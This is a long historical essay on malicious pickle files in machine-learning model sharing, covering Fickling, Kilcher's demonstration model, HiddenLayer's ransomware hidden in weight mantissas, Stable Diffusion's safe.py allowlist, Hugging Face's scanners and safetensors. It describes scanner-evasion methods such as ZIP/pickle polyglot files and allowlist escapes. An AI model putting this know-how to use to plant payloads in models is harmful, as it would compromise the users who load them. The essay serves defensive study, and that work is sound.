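On 25 January 2021, Trail of Bits wrote to PyTorch's maintainers about the danger of sharing models as pickles. On 15 March the company published its concerns in *Never a dill moment* and released Fickling, a free tool that shows what a pickle would do and can add code to it. Fickling's code repository dates from 21 January, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

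Earlier writers on pickle had mostly addressed programmers or people who break into systems. Evan Sultanik, a principal researcher at Trail of Bits, and his colleagues also wrote for people who train and use models. Trail of Bits pointed out that many of these people have no background in computer science, let alone security. A company can publish a trained model while keeping its data and algorithms private, so people tend to treat the model as a free by-product and share it readily.

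### How Fickling reads a pickle

Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine. It uses symbolic execution, which means it follows the same instructions in the same order but works with descriptions of objects instead of the objects themselves.

At GLOBAL, Fickling only notes which import the file asks for. At REDUCE, it writes a line of code that would call the function and gives the result a name, such as `_var0`, so that later lines can refer to it. At STOP, Fickling assigns whatever is on top of the stack to a variable named `result`. The user gets a short Python program that would do the same thing as loading the file. For the earlier example with the added greeting, it would look roughly like this:

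```python
_var0 = exec('print("Hello from the file")')
result = 'the data you asked for'
```

Turning low-level instructions back into readable code like this is called decompiling. It works well on pickles because they have no loops or conditions, so Fickling has only one path to follow. For more detail, users can request a trace, which lists each instruction and what it adds to or removes from the stack.

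Even with the translation, if a file calls an obscure function from an installed library, the reader still has to find out what that function does. Early versions of Fickling also could not follow every instruction. For example, version 0.1.0 added support for OBJ, an opcode that creates an object by calling its class, according to release notes copied by the security service Safety CLI.

### What a clean result means

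Fickling can also search the translated program for signs of an attack. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the file called `eval`, a function similar to `exec`, and Fickling flagged the call as "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file".

When Fickling checked a harmless list of numbers, it reported only that it had failed to find any overtly unsafe code. It added that the file might still be unsafe and told the user not to load it if it came from an untrusted source. Fickling could therefore give users a good reason to reject a file, but when it found nothing, they were left with the same advice as in Python's manual.

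Trail of Bits later made Fickling's check more informative. Its *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems*, published in March 2024, gives the example of a file that calls `system`, a function for running shell commands, and never uses the result. Fickling reports both the call and the unused result. The unused result is suspicious because an ordinary model file calls functions to build parts of the model. It is the weaker sign, though, and an attacker can avoid it with Slaviero's method of replacing an item inside the pickle.

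### The altered tutorial model

Fickling's third function is to insert code into an existing pickle, as Slaviero's Anapickle had done in 2011. Trail of Bits demonstrated it on a model from the official PyTorch tutorial. When someone loaded the altered model, it listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. The researchers assumed this folder would hold private models and code, as it might well on a model developer's computer.

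The attack did not rely on a bug in PyTorch, and it showed PyTorch users the danger in a program they used, with a model they might recognize.

Trail of Bits were also concerned about cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure ML, which ran models supplied by customers. A customer could attack the company running the service by uploading a malicious model, which could disrupt the service or run code in an environment that Microsoft probably assumed was private. If the service did not separate its customers' jobs properly, the model might also copy other customers' models. Trail of Bits did not report trying this on Azure. A service that lets customers run their own programs has to isolate them anyway, so the danger is greatest where the operator thinks of a model as only data.

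None of the machine learning libraries that Trail of Bits inspected used Python's option to restrict what a pickle can import. The company's article doesn't give the number of libraries, but its abstract for a later talk names PyTorch and spaCy, a text-processing library, as possible targets. Trail of Bits thought attackers could almost always get around such restrictions anyway.

The researchers also knew of no model format that included a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents and used to detect changes. Some libraries could check a download, but they left the check off by default and read the expected value from the filename, which an attacker could also change. Neither a better checksum nor a digital signature would have protected users from a malicious publisher.

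### What the maintainers answered

On 25 January 2021, Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub, an index of models with links to their code on GitHub. The maintainers answered two days later.

According to Trail of Bits, PyTorch's maintainers said they would consider adding more warnings to PyTorch and PyTorch Hub. They checked models submitted to the hub for quality and usefulness, but did not investigate the publishers or carefully audit the code before linking to it. Users were responsible for making sure that a model came from a trustworthy source. Trail of Bits had recommended a safer way of saving models, but the maintainers did not appear to be adopting it.

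Trail of Bits did not think this was enough. Attackers were increasingly publishing malicious software packages under misspelled versions of popular names, and they could do the same with models. They could also slip a payload into a legitimate model while the source code published with it still looked harmless, so a user who had checked the publisher and read the code would still load the payload. According to Trail of Bits, the only way to catch this was to inspect the model file by hand with a tool like Fickling.

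The maintainers had a point, because using someone else's model often means running their code as well. In his later post on Made of Bugs, Elhage agrees that both the code and the model file can be dangerous, but explains why the file is in some ways worse. A careful user can review one version of the code and keep using it, but the program may still download the model file each time it runs, so the file can change after the review.

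### How hard it would have been to leave pickle

Trail of Bits called moving away from pickle "relatively straightforward for most frameworks" and "an easy win for security". For PyTorch, they proposed saving the state dict as JSON. PyTorch would also need a new way to save the model's structure, such as the number and types of its layers. They cited ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as proof that a format could describe models without pickle.

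The claim holds up fairly well for the weights. Elhage writes that most PyTorch files need only tensors, text, lists and dictionaries. Kellas and colleagues later tested something close to this by using Fickling to list the functions and classes that each model needed in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 1,207 of these repositories, PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only`, would have accepted every model. A simpler format would probably have been enough for most of these.

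JSON was a poor choice because it stores numbers as text. A typical weight takes four bytes in binary but may need ten or more characters in JSON, which makes the file much larger for a model with millions of weights. A simple binary format could have avoided this, so the flaw was more in the choice of JSON than in the idea of leaving pickle.

The other 219 repositories, or 15.4%, had at least one model that would not load with `weights_only`. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Their models used 36 functions and classes outside PyTorch's allowlist, many of them from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, turned the restricted mode off so that their models would load, which removed the protection for everyone who loaded a model through flair.

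A model's structure is harder to save than its weights. A PyTorch model is defined by Python code that can use loops and conditions to decide how data moves through the layers, so a list of layers may not be enough to rebuild the model. ONNX helps when a model uses standard operations, but Kellas and colleagues note that converting models between formats still causes problems.

Even when a user saves a whole model with pickle, the file records only where to find the model's class, as PyTorch's tutorial explains. The recipient still needs the code, so sending the weights in a safer format would be less inconvenient than it first appears.

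They would mainly lose convenience, and Elhage explains why this matters to researchers. In his example, a researcher is trying many versions of a model and may want to change any part of it. With pickle, she can even store a Python function among the model's settings, for example to try a different calculation between two layers. With JSON, she would have to name each function and write code to look it up. Most of her experiments will fail and she will throw away their code, so she has little reason to design a format for them.

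Elhage once viewed researchers' use of pickle with horror and some disdain. After several years of working in machine learning, he no longer thought the problem was trivial or came only from ignorance or laziness. He still considered pickle reasonable only for a research team's own files. He thought the trouble was that the habit had spread to tools such as PyTorch, whose users share files with strangers.

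Old files were another obstacle, because people would have gone on loading the pickles they already had even if PyTorch had adopted a new format in 2021. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model, PyTorch recommends turning the restricted mode off. Trail of Bits were right that most published weights did not need pickle, but the phrase "relatively straightforward" understated the work of replacing it for everything researchers saved.

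### Reception

The news site The Register covered Fickling under the headline *Trail of Bits security peeps emit tool to weaponize Python's insecure pickle*. It reported the warning about models and the maintainers' reply, and mentioned that a developer had complained about pickle on PyTorch's GitHub page a few weeks earlier.

On 7 August 2021, Suha Sabi Hussain of Trail of Bits gave a half-hour talk on the subject at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, according to the schedule published by the organizer of its AI sessions, AI Village (2021). In the abstract, Trail of Bits presented Fickling as a way for security testers hired to attack systems to create malicious model files. This audience suited the tool but probably included few of the people who were downloading models without checks.

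Fickling later became useful to defenders. The security company JFrog describes using it to extract a payload that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. For suspicious models, JFrog recommends decompiling the pickle with a tool such as Fickling and reading the resulting Python.

The 2024 update made Fickling easier to use on models. Until then, Trail of Bits had described it mainly as a tool for pickles, but a PyTorch file can be a ZIP archive, several pickles in a row or another format. The update enabled Fickling to distinguish eight of these formats. This helps because one file can be valid in two formats. For example, Python stops reading a pickle at the STOP instruction and ignores what follows, while many programs that read ZIP archives ignore anything before the archive, so an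 attacker can append a ZIP archive to a pickle. A scanner might then examine a harmless model in one part while the user's program loads a different model from the other.

### The 2025 allowlist

In 2025 Trail of Bits added a scanner to Fickling that works from an allowlist. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* explains that other scanners relied on a denylist of known dangerous imports, which would have to cover nearly every Python library to be complete. The researchers showed the problem by uploading a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face. The file could replace the expected model with one from the attacker, and the site's scanners did not flag it.

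To build the allowlist, they examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. Most used the same few imports. The researchers approved an import only if it could not do any of the following:

- run code, directly or indirectly
- read or change an object's attributes or items
- import or find other Python objects
- start loading another serialized file

The second rule excludes `getattr`, the function Slaviero used to escape an allowlist in 2011. The drawback is that legitimate files use it too. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that the Transformers library automatically saves settings files that use `getattr`, and that such files are very common.

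A programmer can turn on the protection with one function call at the start of a program. Fickling then checks each import as a pickle loads and stops the loading if the import is not on the list of allowed imports. The programmer can add imports for a particular model but has to judge whether they are safe, as the PyPI page *Fickling* warns.

In Trail of Bits' own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones, and an allowlist will catch any payload that needs an import not on the list. The 99% figure is more useful, because people will turn off a scanner that often rejects harmless models. But the clean files came from Hugging Face, as did the files used to build the list, and Trail of Bits does not say whether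 the two sets overlapped.

NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a bug that made Fickling's general safety check skip its allowlist. This check is separate from the one-line protection. The bug affected versions up to 0.1.11, which came out in May 2026. Fickling could rate a file containing a payload as likely safe, and the payload would then run if the programmer was using Fickling's own loading function.

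Ohayon and colleagues tested Fickling before that bug became public. Fickling correctly identified 57% of the malicious files and 86% of the harmless files they had collected from Hugging Face. This was the best overall result among the five existing scanners they tried. Two of the others flagged every harmless file, and two missed nearly all the malicious ones. In a separate test, Fickling caught only one of five real malicious files, which were chosen partly because they evade scanners.

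The bug may explain some of the misses, though the researchers do not specify which parts of the check were active. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of files out of all 727, so they probably exclude files that Fickling failed to process. Ohayon and colleagues were promoting their own scanner, but they used Fickling's decompiler to turn the pickles into Python, then inspected the code to decide which of the 727 files were malicious.

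## Demonstrations in 2022 and the Stable Diffusion checkpoints

In 2022 three security specialists or companies, a blogger and a YouTuber repeated the attack that Trail of Bits had shown on a PyTorch model. Most added little to the technique, but some addressed the people who load models, whom earlier writers on pickle had mostly ignored.

### A warning for data scientists

Robust Intelligence published *Pickle Serialization in Data Science: A Ticking Time Bomb* on its company blog on 27 January 2022. A few weeks earlier, companies and governments had rushed to repair their servers because of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library. Robust Intelligence expected data scientists to feel safe because they wrote Python, but warned that if they recognized the line `model = torch.load(path)`, their organization's machines might be at a similar risk. The post included a few lines of code for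 making a file that prints "boom" when loaded.

The comparison with Log4j was only partly right. Both problems let an attacker run any program, but an attacker could exploit Log4j by sending text to a server, while a malicious model does nothing until somebody loads it. Robust Intelligence described people's habits more accurately when it wrote that loading pickles of doubtful origin had become "second nature" to data scientists, and that popular libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers used the format freely.

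Robust Intelligence gave readers little useful advice. It said that no future version of pickle would be made secure and that there was no straightforward way to detect or prevent exploits. The only remedy it offered was its own testing service, although Fickling had been freely available for ten months. Readers could stop using strangers' models, but the company had just told them that a system without such models could quickly become obsolete.

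### Back to DEF CON

On 12 August, a security engineer known as ColdwaterQ gave a 20-minute talk, *Backdooring Pickles*, at DEF CON, where Hussain had presented Fickling the year before. ColdwaterQ worked on Nvidia's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. ColdwaterQ (2022) started from "Sour Pickles" and argued that things had only got worse since, because the developers of machine learning frameworks had adopted pickle.

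ColdwaterQ promised to show how simple it is to add a backdoor to any pickled object, using models as the example. He also promised to show how to save a model so that nobody could insert malicious code into it, which made him one of the few speakers with advice for people who publish models. This advice can't protect users on its own, because attackers will keep publishing pickles, and users are safe from them only if the loading program doesn't run them.

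### The model that opened a web page

Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, uploaded a small language model as a demonstration to Hugging Face, the site where practitioners get their models. He called it "totally-harmless-model" and made a video about the danger of loading such files. The model was last updated on 31 August 2022, according to his profile, so he probably released the video around then or soon afterwards.

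On the page for *totally-harmless-model*, ykilcher wrote only "Just a regular old model..." and gave the usual two lines of code for loading it. Running them opens a web browser. Sonatype's *AI Model Security* explains that the weights in the archive may well be genuine, but the data.pkl file beside them opens the browser to a page on Kilcher's website. There he warns that something as simple as loading a model can run arbitrary code.

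The change to the file was tiny. Hugging Face lists four imports for it. Three are ordinary parts of a PyTorch model, and the fourth is `eval`. Hugging Face now marks the file as unsafe.

Kilcher's example was easier to try than the earlier ones because people could load a model as they normally did, without installing Fickling or writing an exploit. It also reached users who had never called `torch.load`, since the code on the model's page calls the Transformers function `from_pretrained`, which loads the pickle internally. Someone who had read Robust Intelligence's post but did not recognize the line about `torch.load` could therefore still have been at risk.

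In *The Hidden Supply Chain Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx describes finding the model while browsing the hub, loading it with a simple script, and being surprised when a browser opened. Inspired by Kilcher's video, the researcher then made a malicious copy of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Transformers lets programmers supply their own function for saving a model, and the researcher used this to replace the state dict with a lookalike class whose `__reduce__` method contained the payload.

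It is hard to tell how many people changed their habits because of Kilcher. The model had few users (its page at one point showed 46 downloads in a month), so most people who learned from it probably did so through the video. The warning had certainly not reached everyone. On 10 September, Coman (2022) posted *Pretrained model security awareness* for other participants in a course by fast.ai, which teaches machine learning to programmers. He wrote that he was new to Python and had not known about the problem.

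### A backdoor in a picture generator

Johann Rehberger, a security specialist who writes about attacks on machine learning, got curious after reading Sultanik's article for Trail of Bits and hearing of ColdwaterQ's talk. In a post in his *Machine Learning Attack Series*, he used Fickling to add a command to a two-year-old file from StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator he had trained to make pictures of huskies. When he then used the program to generate new pictures, it ran the command and produced the pictures as usual.

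Rehberger had made the file in Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's computers. Colab keeps its users' projects apart, but many users connect their Google Drive to a project, and he realized that a malicious pickle could then read whatever they kept there. The same risk applies to any sandbox connected to a user's private files.

He recommended opening only pickles that you made yourself or trust, and described two Fickling commands for examining the others. He also listed the fact that pickle files are programs among the format's "surprises". Ordinary users can hardly be blamed for not knowing this if it surprised someone whose job is to attack machine learning systems.

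### Ransomware in the weights

The earlier demonstrations had used harmless payloads. *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), published on 6 December, used a well-known piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The three worked for HiddenLayer, which sells security for machine learning. Researchers usually demonstrate an exploit by having it open the Windows calculator, but these three hoped that the ransomware's destructiveness would impress the people responsible for companies' security.

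They also wanted to get the ransomware past antivirus software, so they hid it among the weights of ResNet18, an image recognition model. Each weight is a 32-bit number. One bit gives its sign, eight give its rough size, and the remaining 23, called the mantissa, give its exact value. The last bits of the mantissa matter very little, as one of HiddenLayer's examples shows.

| Bits set to 1 | Value of the weight | Change in size |
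|---|---|---|
| None | -0.0078125 | none |
| The last 8 bits of the mantissa | -0.0078127375 | 0.00000024 |
| All 23 bits of the mantissa | -0.0156249991 | 0.0078 |

An attacker can therefore split a program into pieces of a few bits and store one piece in the last bits of each weight, often with very little effect on the model's performance. The largest layer of ResNet18 has 2,359,296 weights, so it can hold about 885 kilobytes at three bits per weight, or about 2.4 megabytes at eight. ResNet18 is a small model, and many others can hold more. HiddenLayer's script also stores the program's length and a hash, a kind of fingerprint, which the attacker can use to check that the program was extracted intact.

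The ransomware hidden in the weights can't run by itself, so the attacker adds code to data.pkl that collects the bits, reassembles the program and starts it when someone loads the model. Antivirus software may not detect anything odd in the weights, but the pickle still has to import a function such as `exec`. A program that permits only the imports a model needs would therefore reject the file without having to find the ransomware. In a format without instructions, the hidden bits would do nothing unless some other program extracted them.

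Wickens and colleagues also used Fickling to scan the data.pkl of an unmodified PyTorch model, and it warned that the functions PyTorch uses to rebuild tensors could execute arbitrary code. A Fickling warning was therefore a much weaker reason for rejecting a PyTorch model than for rejecting a simple pickle. Someone who checked a few ordinary models would soon learn to ignore the warning.

HiddenLayer also looked beyond PyTorch. In a table of 16 ways to save a model, it marked nine as able to run code on loading, including ONNX, which Trail of Bits had recommended as an alternative to pickle. It marked the other seven, including TensorFlow's SavedModel, as unable to do so. The table covers only loading, not what a model's operations may do when someone runs the model.

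According to EEDesignIt's *Uh Oh! Machine Learning and Ransomware*, HiddenLayer's recommendations included looking for threats in advance, evaluating how models behave, and using cryptographic hashes. Testing a model's behavior would come too late to stop this payload, and a hash, like a checksum, does not protect against a malicious publisher.

In a 2023 interview on The CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday*, Bonner said his team had realized early on that running code through models was "low-hanging fruit".

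### Strangers' checkpoints for Stable Diffusion

By then, a large group of amateurs was already worried about pickles. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022, and anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home. Many did so through a free program by a developer called AUTOMATIC1111, where they installed a model by putting a file in a folder. A copy of the project's page from 12 October, *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), shows that users could already switch between checkpoints while the program was running and merge two checkpoints into one.

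Users soon shared many versions of Stable Diffusion that they had trained further on particular subjects or styles. They also exchanged smaller add-on files, called embeddings and hypernetworks, that change the images the model produces. These files could contain malicious pickles too.

Model files often had no publisher to trust. On 6 October someone broke into NovelAI, a company that offered its own version of Stable Diffusion, and its models were soon circulating. An anonymous guide from that month, *sdg FAQ*, explained how to download the leaked files by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, and which folders to put them in. On 19 October a Chinese guide at novelai.dev reported that links to various models were failing and asked readers to help with backup links. Each new copy gave someone a chance to alter the file. Following Python's advice to load only trusted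 data would have ruled out most of this activity.

### How safe.py works

AUTOMATIC1111's program got a check for malicious pickles that autumn, in a file called safe.py. Questianon's news bulletin for Stable Diffusion users, in *SD RESOURCE GOLDMINE 2*, mentions the check under 5 and 6 November 2022, but it may be somewhat older because the bulletin sometimes listed changes late. A comment at the top of the code credits a script by an anonymous user of /h/, a board on the forum 4chan.

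The check replaces pickle's import method, `find_class`, with a version that consults an allowlist. Simplified, it looks like this:

```python
ALLOWED = {
    ("collections", "OrderedDict"),
    ("torch._utils", "_rebuild_tensor_v2"),
    ("torch", "HalfStorage"),
    # and twelve others
}

class CheckingUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in ALLOWED:
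            raise pickle.UnpicklingError("import not allowed")
        return super().find_class(module, name)
```

An early copy of the real code on Hugging Face permits 15 names. Most belong to PyTorch or NumPy and help rebuild tensors and other numerical data. Two come from PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models.

The program replaces `torch.load` with its own function, so the check applies whenever any part of the program calls `torch.load` in the usual way. If the file is a ZIP archive, safe.py first checks that the archive contains only the expected files. It then loads data.pkl with the restricted unpickler, substituting empty containers for the weights so it doesn't have to read them. It passes the file to the real `torch.load` only if this succeeds.

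If anything goes wrong during the check, the user sees a message that the file may be malicious and that the program will not read it. The next line explains how to turn off the check by starting the program with the option `--disable-safe-unpickle`.

This simple check would have stopped most of the attacks described so far. It would have rejected Kilcher's model because three of the model's imports are on the allowlist but `eval` is not. None of the four functions that HiddenLayer's script offered for running the payload is on the list either.

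The check also had weak points. It worked out a file's format separately from `torch.load`, so with one of the two-format files that Trail of Bits later described, it might have checked a harmless pickle while PyTorch loaded a different one. In March 2023 a programmer called CodeZombie published a replacement for safe.py, calling the original "not safe at all". CodeZombie considered it unacceptable to run a pickle's instructions even with restrictions, and the replacement loads only safetensors files. This is the safer design, but CodeZombie gave no example of a payload that got past the original. Users of the replacement had to find or make a safetensors copy of each model.

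### False alarms

An allowlist also rejects harmless files that its author did not foresee. In *Error Message in Automatic WebUI*, a post on one model's Hugging Face page, the user AM1917 reported getting the message about a malicious file. AM1917 found this "very strange" after following exactly the same routine with other models.

AM1917 could not easily tell what was wrong, because the early version of safe.py gave the same warning for a forbidden import, an archive with unexpected filenames, and a damaged download. It also printed the technical error, but this would mean little to someone who only wanted to make pictures. The most prominent practical advice on the screen was how to turn off the check. This was bad advice for someone who may have just downloaded malware, though without the switch some users could not have loaded legitimate models.

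The developers later made the check more precise. A newer copy on Hugging Face warns users when a rejected file is most likely corrupted. It also lets the author of an extension, an add-on for the program, approve further imports for a particular file. The alternative is to skip the check with `unsafe_torch_load`, a function the developers describe as "definitely unsafe". This is close to Lincoln Loop's idea of putting the warning in the function's name.

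### Scanners and suspicions

Users had other tools as well. On 5 November, questianon's bulletin announced a "pickle inspector" from a machine learning chat server, and its next entry announced a scanner made for Stable Diffusion's models, hypernetworks and embeddings. A YouTube video called *DON'T GET HACKED Using Stable Diffusion Models! DO This NOW!* explained unpickling and showed viewers how to install two scanners and use them on every model they downloaded.

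The danger became part of everyday conversation. In the bulletin, "pickled" means that a file contains malicious code, and safetensors is "the unpicklable format". A warning near the top tells readers to treat checkpoints like any random download from the internet.

The bulletin's entry on a model called Anything V3 shows that users still wanted the model even though they knew it might be dangerous. It was a Chinese continuation of NovelAI's model, and copies were available on Hugging Face, through a torrent and on the Chinese file-sharing service Baidu. Questianon noticed that two of the Baidu links differed by a single letter and thought this might mean the file was malicious. The model had passed both AUTOMATIC1111's check and the new scanner, but questianon still warned that there was no guarantee it was safe and that it "might be ccp spyware" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party).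 The bulletin included the links despite this warning.

### Why hobbyists got a default check first

PyTorch's developers did not make their own restricted mode the default until 2025, more than two years after safe.py. Until then, researchers who called `torch.load` had to turn on the protection themselves, while people generating images at home had it by default.

The main reason is probably that AUTOMATIC1111 had a much easier problem than PyTorch. The program loaded a few kinds of files for one family of models, and 15 names covered most of them. PyTorch's users save almost anything, and a stricter default would have broken programs that its developers had never seen. When AUTOMATIC1111's check rejected a good file, a hobbyist lost some time and could try another model or turn the check off. NumPy's developers had been in a similar position, since most of their users' files did not need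 pickle.

The users' circumstances also mattered. It was harder for them to trust a stolen model from an anonymous torrent than for a researcher to trust one from a well-known laboratory, and they would run the file on home computers that held their passwords and photographs. The program had also just had a different kind of security problem. On 14 October, novelai.dev reported a flaw in the web interface that let attackers run code, and told users to install the new version and set a password. This may have made people more receptive to a check on model files, though nothing directly connects the two.

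People who felt at risk wrote the check in safe.py to protect themselves, and one developer could distribute it to everyone who used the program. Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer had little to do with it. HiddenLayer published its research a month after the bulletin mentioned safe.py, and the code credits an anonymous user.

### Whether anyone was attacked

There is no good evidence that anyone attacked Stable Diffusion users with a malicious checkpoint that autumn. The bulletin's news from 31 October to 10 November marks several files as possibly "pickled" but reports no confirmed case. An attack could have gone unnoticed, since a carefully written payload leaves the model working. But these users were running scanners and discussing their suspicions in public, so a widespread attack would probably have been discovered.

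Malicious pickles did exist by then. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files*, published on 20 December 2022, described three that people had uploaded to public repositories that year. All three could give an attacker a foothold on the victim's computer. HiddenLayer did not identify any of them as a Stable Diffusion checkpoint, and one had the filename of a website icon. The company could not be sure that anyone had used them in a real attack.

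Criminals later attacked people who make AI art through extensions instead of model files. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a group called NullBulge targeted extensions and modifications for AI art programs and games in 2024, spreading malicious code through GitHub, Reddit and Hugging Face. Checking model files does not stop this kind of attack, because an extension is separate code that the user chooses to install. In 2022 questianon listed several plugins for image editors without checking their safety, telling readers that they were open source, "so you can check them yourself".

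## Hugging Face's scanner and the safetensors format

In the late summer of 2022, Hugging Face began examining models as soon as people uploaded them, whereas AUTOMATIC1111's program could check a model only after someone had downloaded it.

Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning has no date, but it links to the manual for Python 3.10.6, which came out in August 2022. The first version of picklescan, a separate tool for finding malicious pickles, came out on 5 September 2022 and the second a day later, according to piwheels' *picklescan*, a list of the tool's releases. The reading list in the first version's description, PyPI's *Python Pickle Malware Scanner*, leaves out Hugging Face's page. The second version's list, also on PyPI, includes it as "Hugging Face Pickle Scanning" by Luc Georges. Hugging Face was therefore very probably scanning by 6 September, about a week after Kilcher last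 changed his model and two months before questianon's bulletin mentioned safe.py.

Georges did not say which warnings had persuaded the company to act. He suggested further reading, including Sangaline's article, Fickling, Willmer's work on rehabilitating pickle and a 2020 article by David Hamann on exploiting pickles. Picklescan's list includes "Sour Pickles" and Kilcher's video, and its author added Sultanik's article for Trail of Bits in the second version. The people who built these defenses clearly knew the earlier warnings, though "Sour Pickles", the oldest on Picklescan's list, was by then eleven years old.

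### How the scan works

Hugging Face describes a process that never loads the pickle:

1. Someone uploads a pickled file, such as `pytorch_model.bin`, and the scan starts.
2. The scanner lists the file's opcodes with `genops`, a function in Python's pickletools module.
3. From GLOBAL and similar opcodes, it collects the names of everything the file would import.
4. It compares these names with Hugging Face's lists of safe and unsafe imports.
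5. The website shows the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

Hugging Face also runs every file through ClamAV, a general antivirus program, but acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits.

Hugging Face's scans do not prevent downloads. According to the company's *Malware Scanning*, if a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors to the repository see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Staff have also written to owners directly. In *Report*, on one model's page, the staff member mcpotato wrote that `posix.system`, a function that runs shell commands, "should not be used" and linked to the documentation.

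Hugging Face tells users that the scan isn't foolproof, that it maintains its lists as best it can, and that it is "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe or not." PyTorch's maintainers had given Trail of Bits much the same answer in 2021. Hugging Face at least gave users a list of imports to check, although most people downloading a model would not know how to interpret it.

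The warning also reaches only some of the people at risk. Trail of Bits describes it as "a little tag" shown to users browsing the hub. A program that calls `from_pretrained` downloads a model by name, and the person running it may have copied that line from a tutorial without visiting the model's page.

Among other designs, Georges had considered loading pickles with a restricted version of Python's unpickler, as AUTOMATIC1111's program soon did. He thought this wouldn't work and cited an exploit from a 2019 hacking competition. He preferred to read the opcodes, because an attacker who used `eval` would always leave a trace of the import. But an attacker can avoid `eval` and choose a less obvious function that isn't on the list of unsafe imports.

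He also proposed an allowlist. Patterns such as `numpy.*`, which would permit everything in NumPy, could keep the list short. This pattern would prevent warnings about many harmless models, but it would also permit any NumPy function that an attacker found a way to misuse.

### Picklescan

Matthieu Maitre of Microsoft started picklescan. Hugging Face had a similar internal tool and joined his project instead of developing its own separately. Maitre used Kilcher's model as the test case, so the first example in picklescan's instructions shows it finding the call to `eval` and reporting one infected file.

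The early versions could not follow everything a pickle can do. According to a list of changes in Safety's *Picklescan*, McPatate, a Hugging Face developer, contributed from version 0.0.7, released in December 2022. That version fixed the handling of files that contain several pickles. The next one, in February 2023, added support for values kept in the memo, which a scanner needs to identify an imported function whose name is stored there. Maitre did not add support for INST, an opcode that imports a class and calls it in one step, until September 2023, a year after the first release.

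The scanner had five releases in 2024 and 16 in 2025, which suggests that maintaining it has become more work.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

In December 2022 a user trained a text classifier with SetFit, a Hugging Face library, and uploaded it to the hub, which marked one of its files as unsafe. Lightrun's *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe* records the exchange that followed. One developer, McPatate, explained that the scan checks a pickle's imports, and suggested that the framework might have done "something fancy" when saving the file. Another wrote that SetFit could not easily stop using joblib, because part of the model could be an ordinary scikit-learn object. The library's developers therefore had no quick way to remove the warning, even though the user had done nothing wrong.

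The hub gives pickles one of three labels. Of the 8,859 recent files with a scan result that Qin and colleagues collected, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". About a third of the files had a "caution" label, so that label is a poor reason to reject a model. The researchers treated all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their tests, so every "unsafe" label in this sample counted as a false alarm. The most popular of those files came from a repository with about 600,000 downloads a month. When the researchers ran picklescan themselves on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177.

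Some files had no label. The researchers found 685 pickles without a valid scan result, about 7% of those they identified. Hugging Face explains that a missing label can mean that a scan is waiting to start, is still running or has failed, but a user could easily mistake it for a sign that nothing was wrong.

Hugging Face later added scanners from other companies. Guardian, made by the security company Protect AI, examines all public repositories and draws on reports from paid bug hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. When it finds code in a model, it analyzes what the code does, because such code "is not always malicious", according to the *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

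Better scanning helps only if people act on the results. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. One, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 repositories. In a closer study of 1,156 Python files, the researchers identified the common ways of using such models, none of which included checking where the model came from.

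These numbers overstate the danger somewhat. Protect AI flags models for several kinds of risk, and a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Developers may also have written their code before the warning appeared, or load a safer file from the same repository. But the study is good evidence that a warning on a website has little effect on code that already uses the model.

### A format without instructions

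When Georges wrote the scanning page, Hugging Face was already experimenting with safetensors, a format its engineer Nicolas Patry created. The company released it in September 2022.

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is a piece of JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file consists of the numbers themselves. For a file containing one tensor with 10 rows and 100 columns, the header could look like this:

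```json
{"embeddings": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [10, 100], "data_offsets": [0, 4000]}}
```

`F32` means each number takes four bytes, so the 1,000 numbers take 4,000 bytes. To load the tensor, a program reads those bytes and arranges them in a grid of the right shape. It never looks up a function by name. If an attacker wrote `exec` in the header as the name of a tensor, the user would get a tensor called `exec`.

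Researchers can't save the state of an unfinished experiment as easily with safetensors as with pickle. Users also have to get the code for the model's structure elsewhere, as they do with PyTorch's files.

Often that code is in a library such as Transformers, but for newer designs it may be in the same repository as the weights. Transformers runs the repository's code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They give DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, as an example of a model that needs this setting. Safetensors does not protect users from malicious code in the repository, but it does separate the code from the weights, so users can read the code before they run it and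 have to agree to run it.

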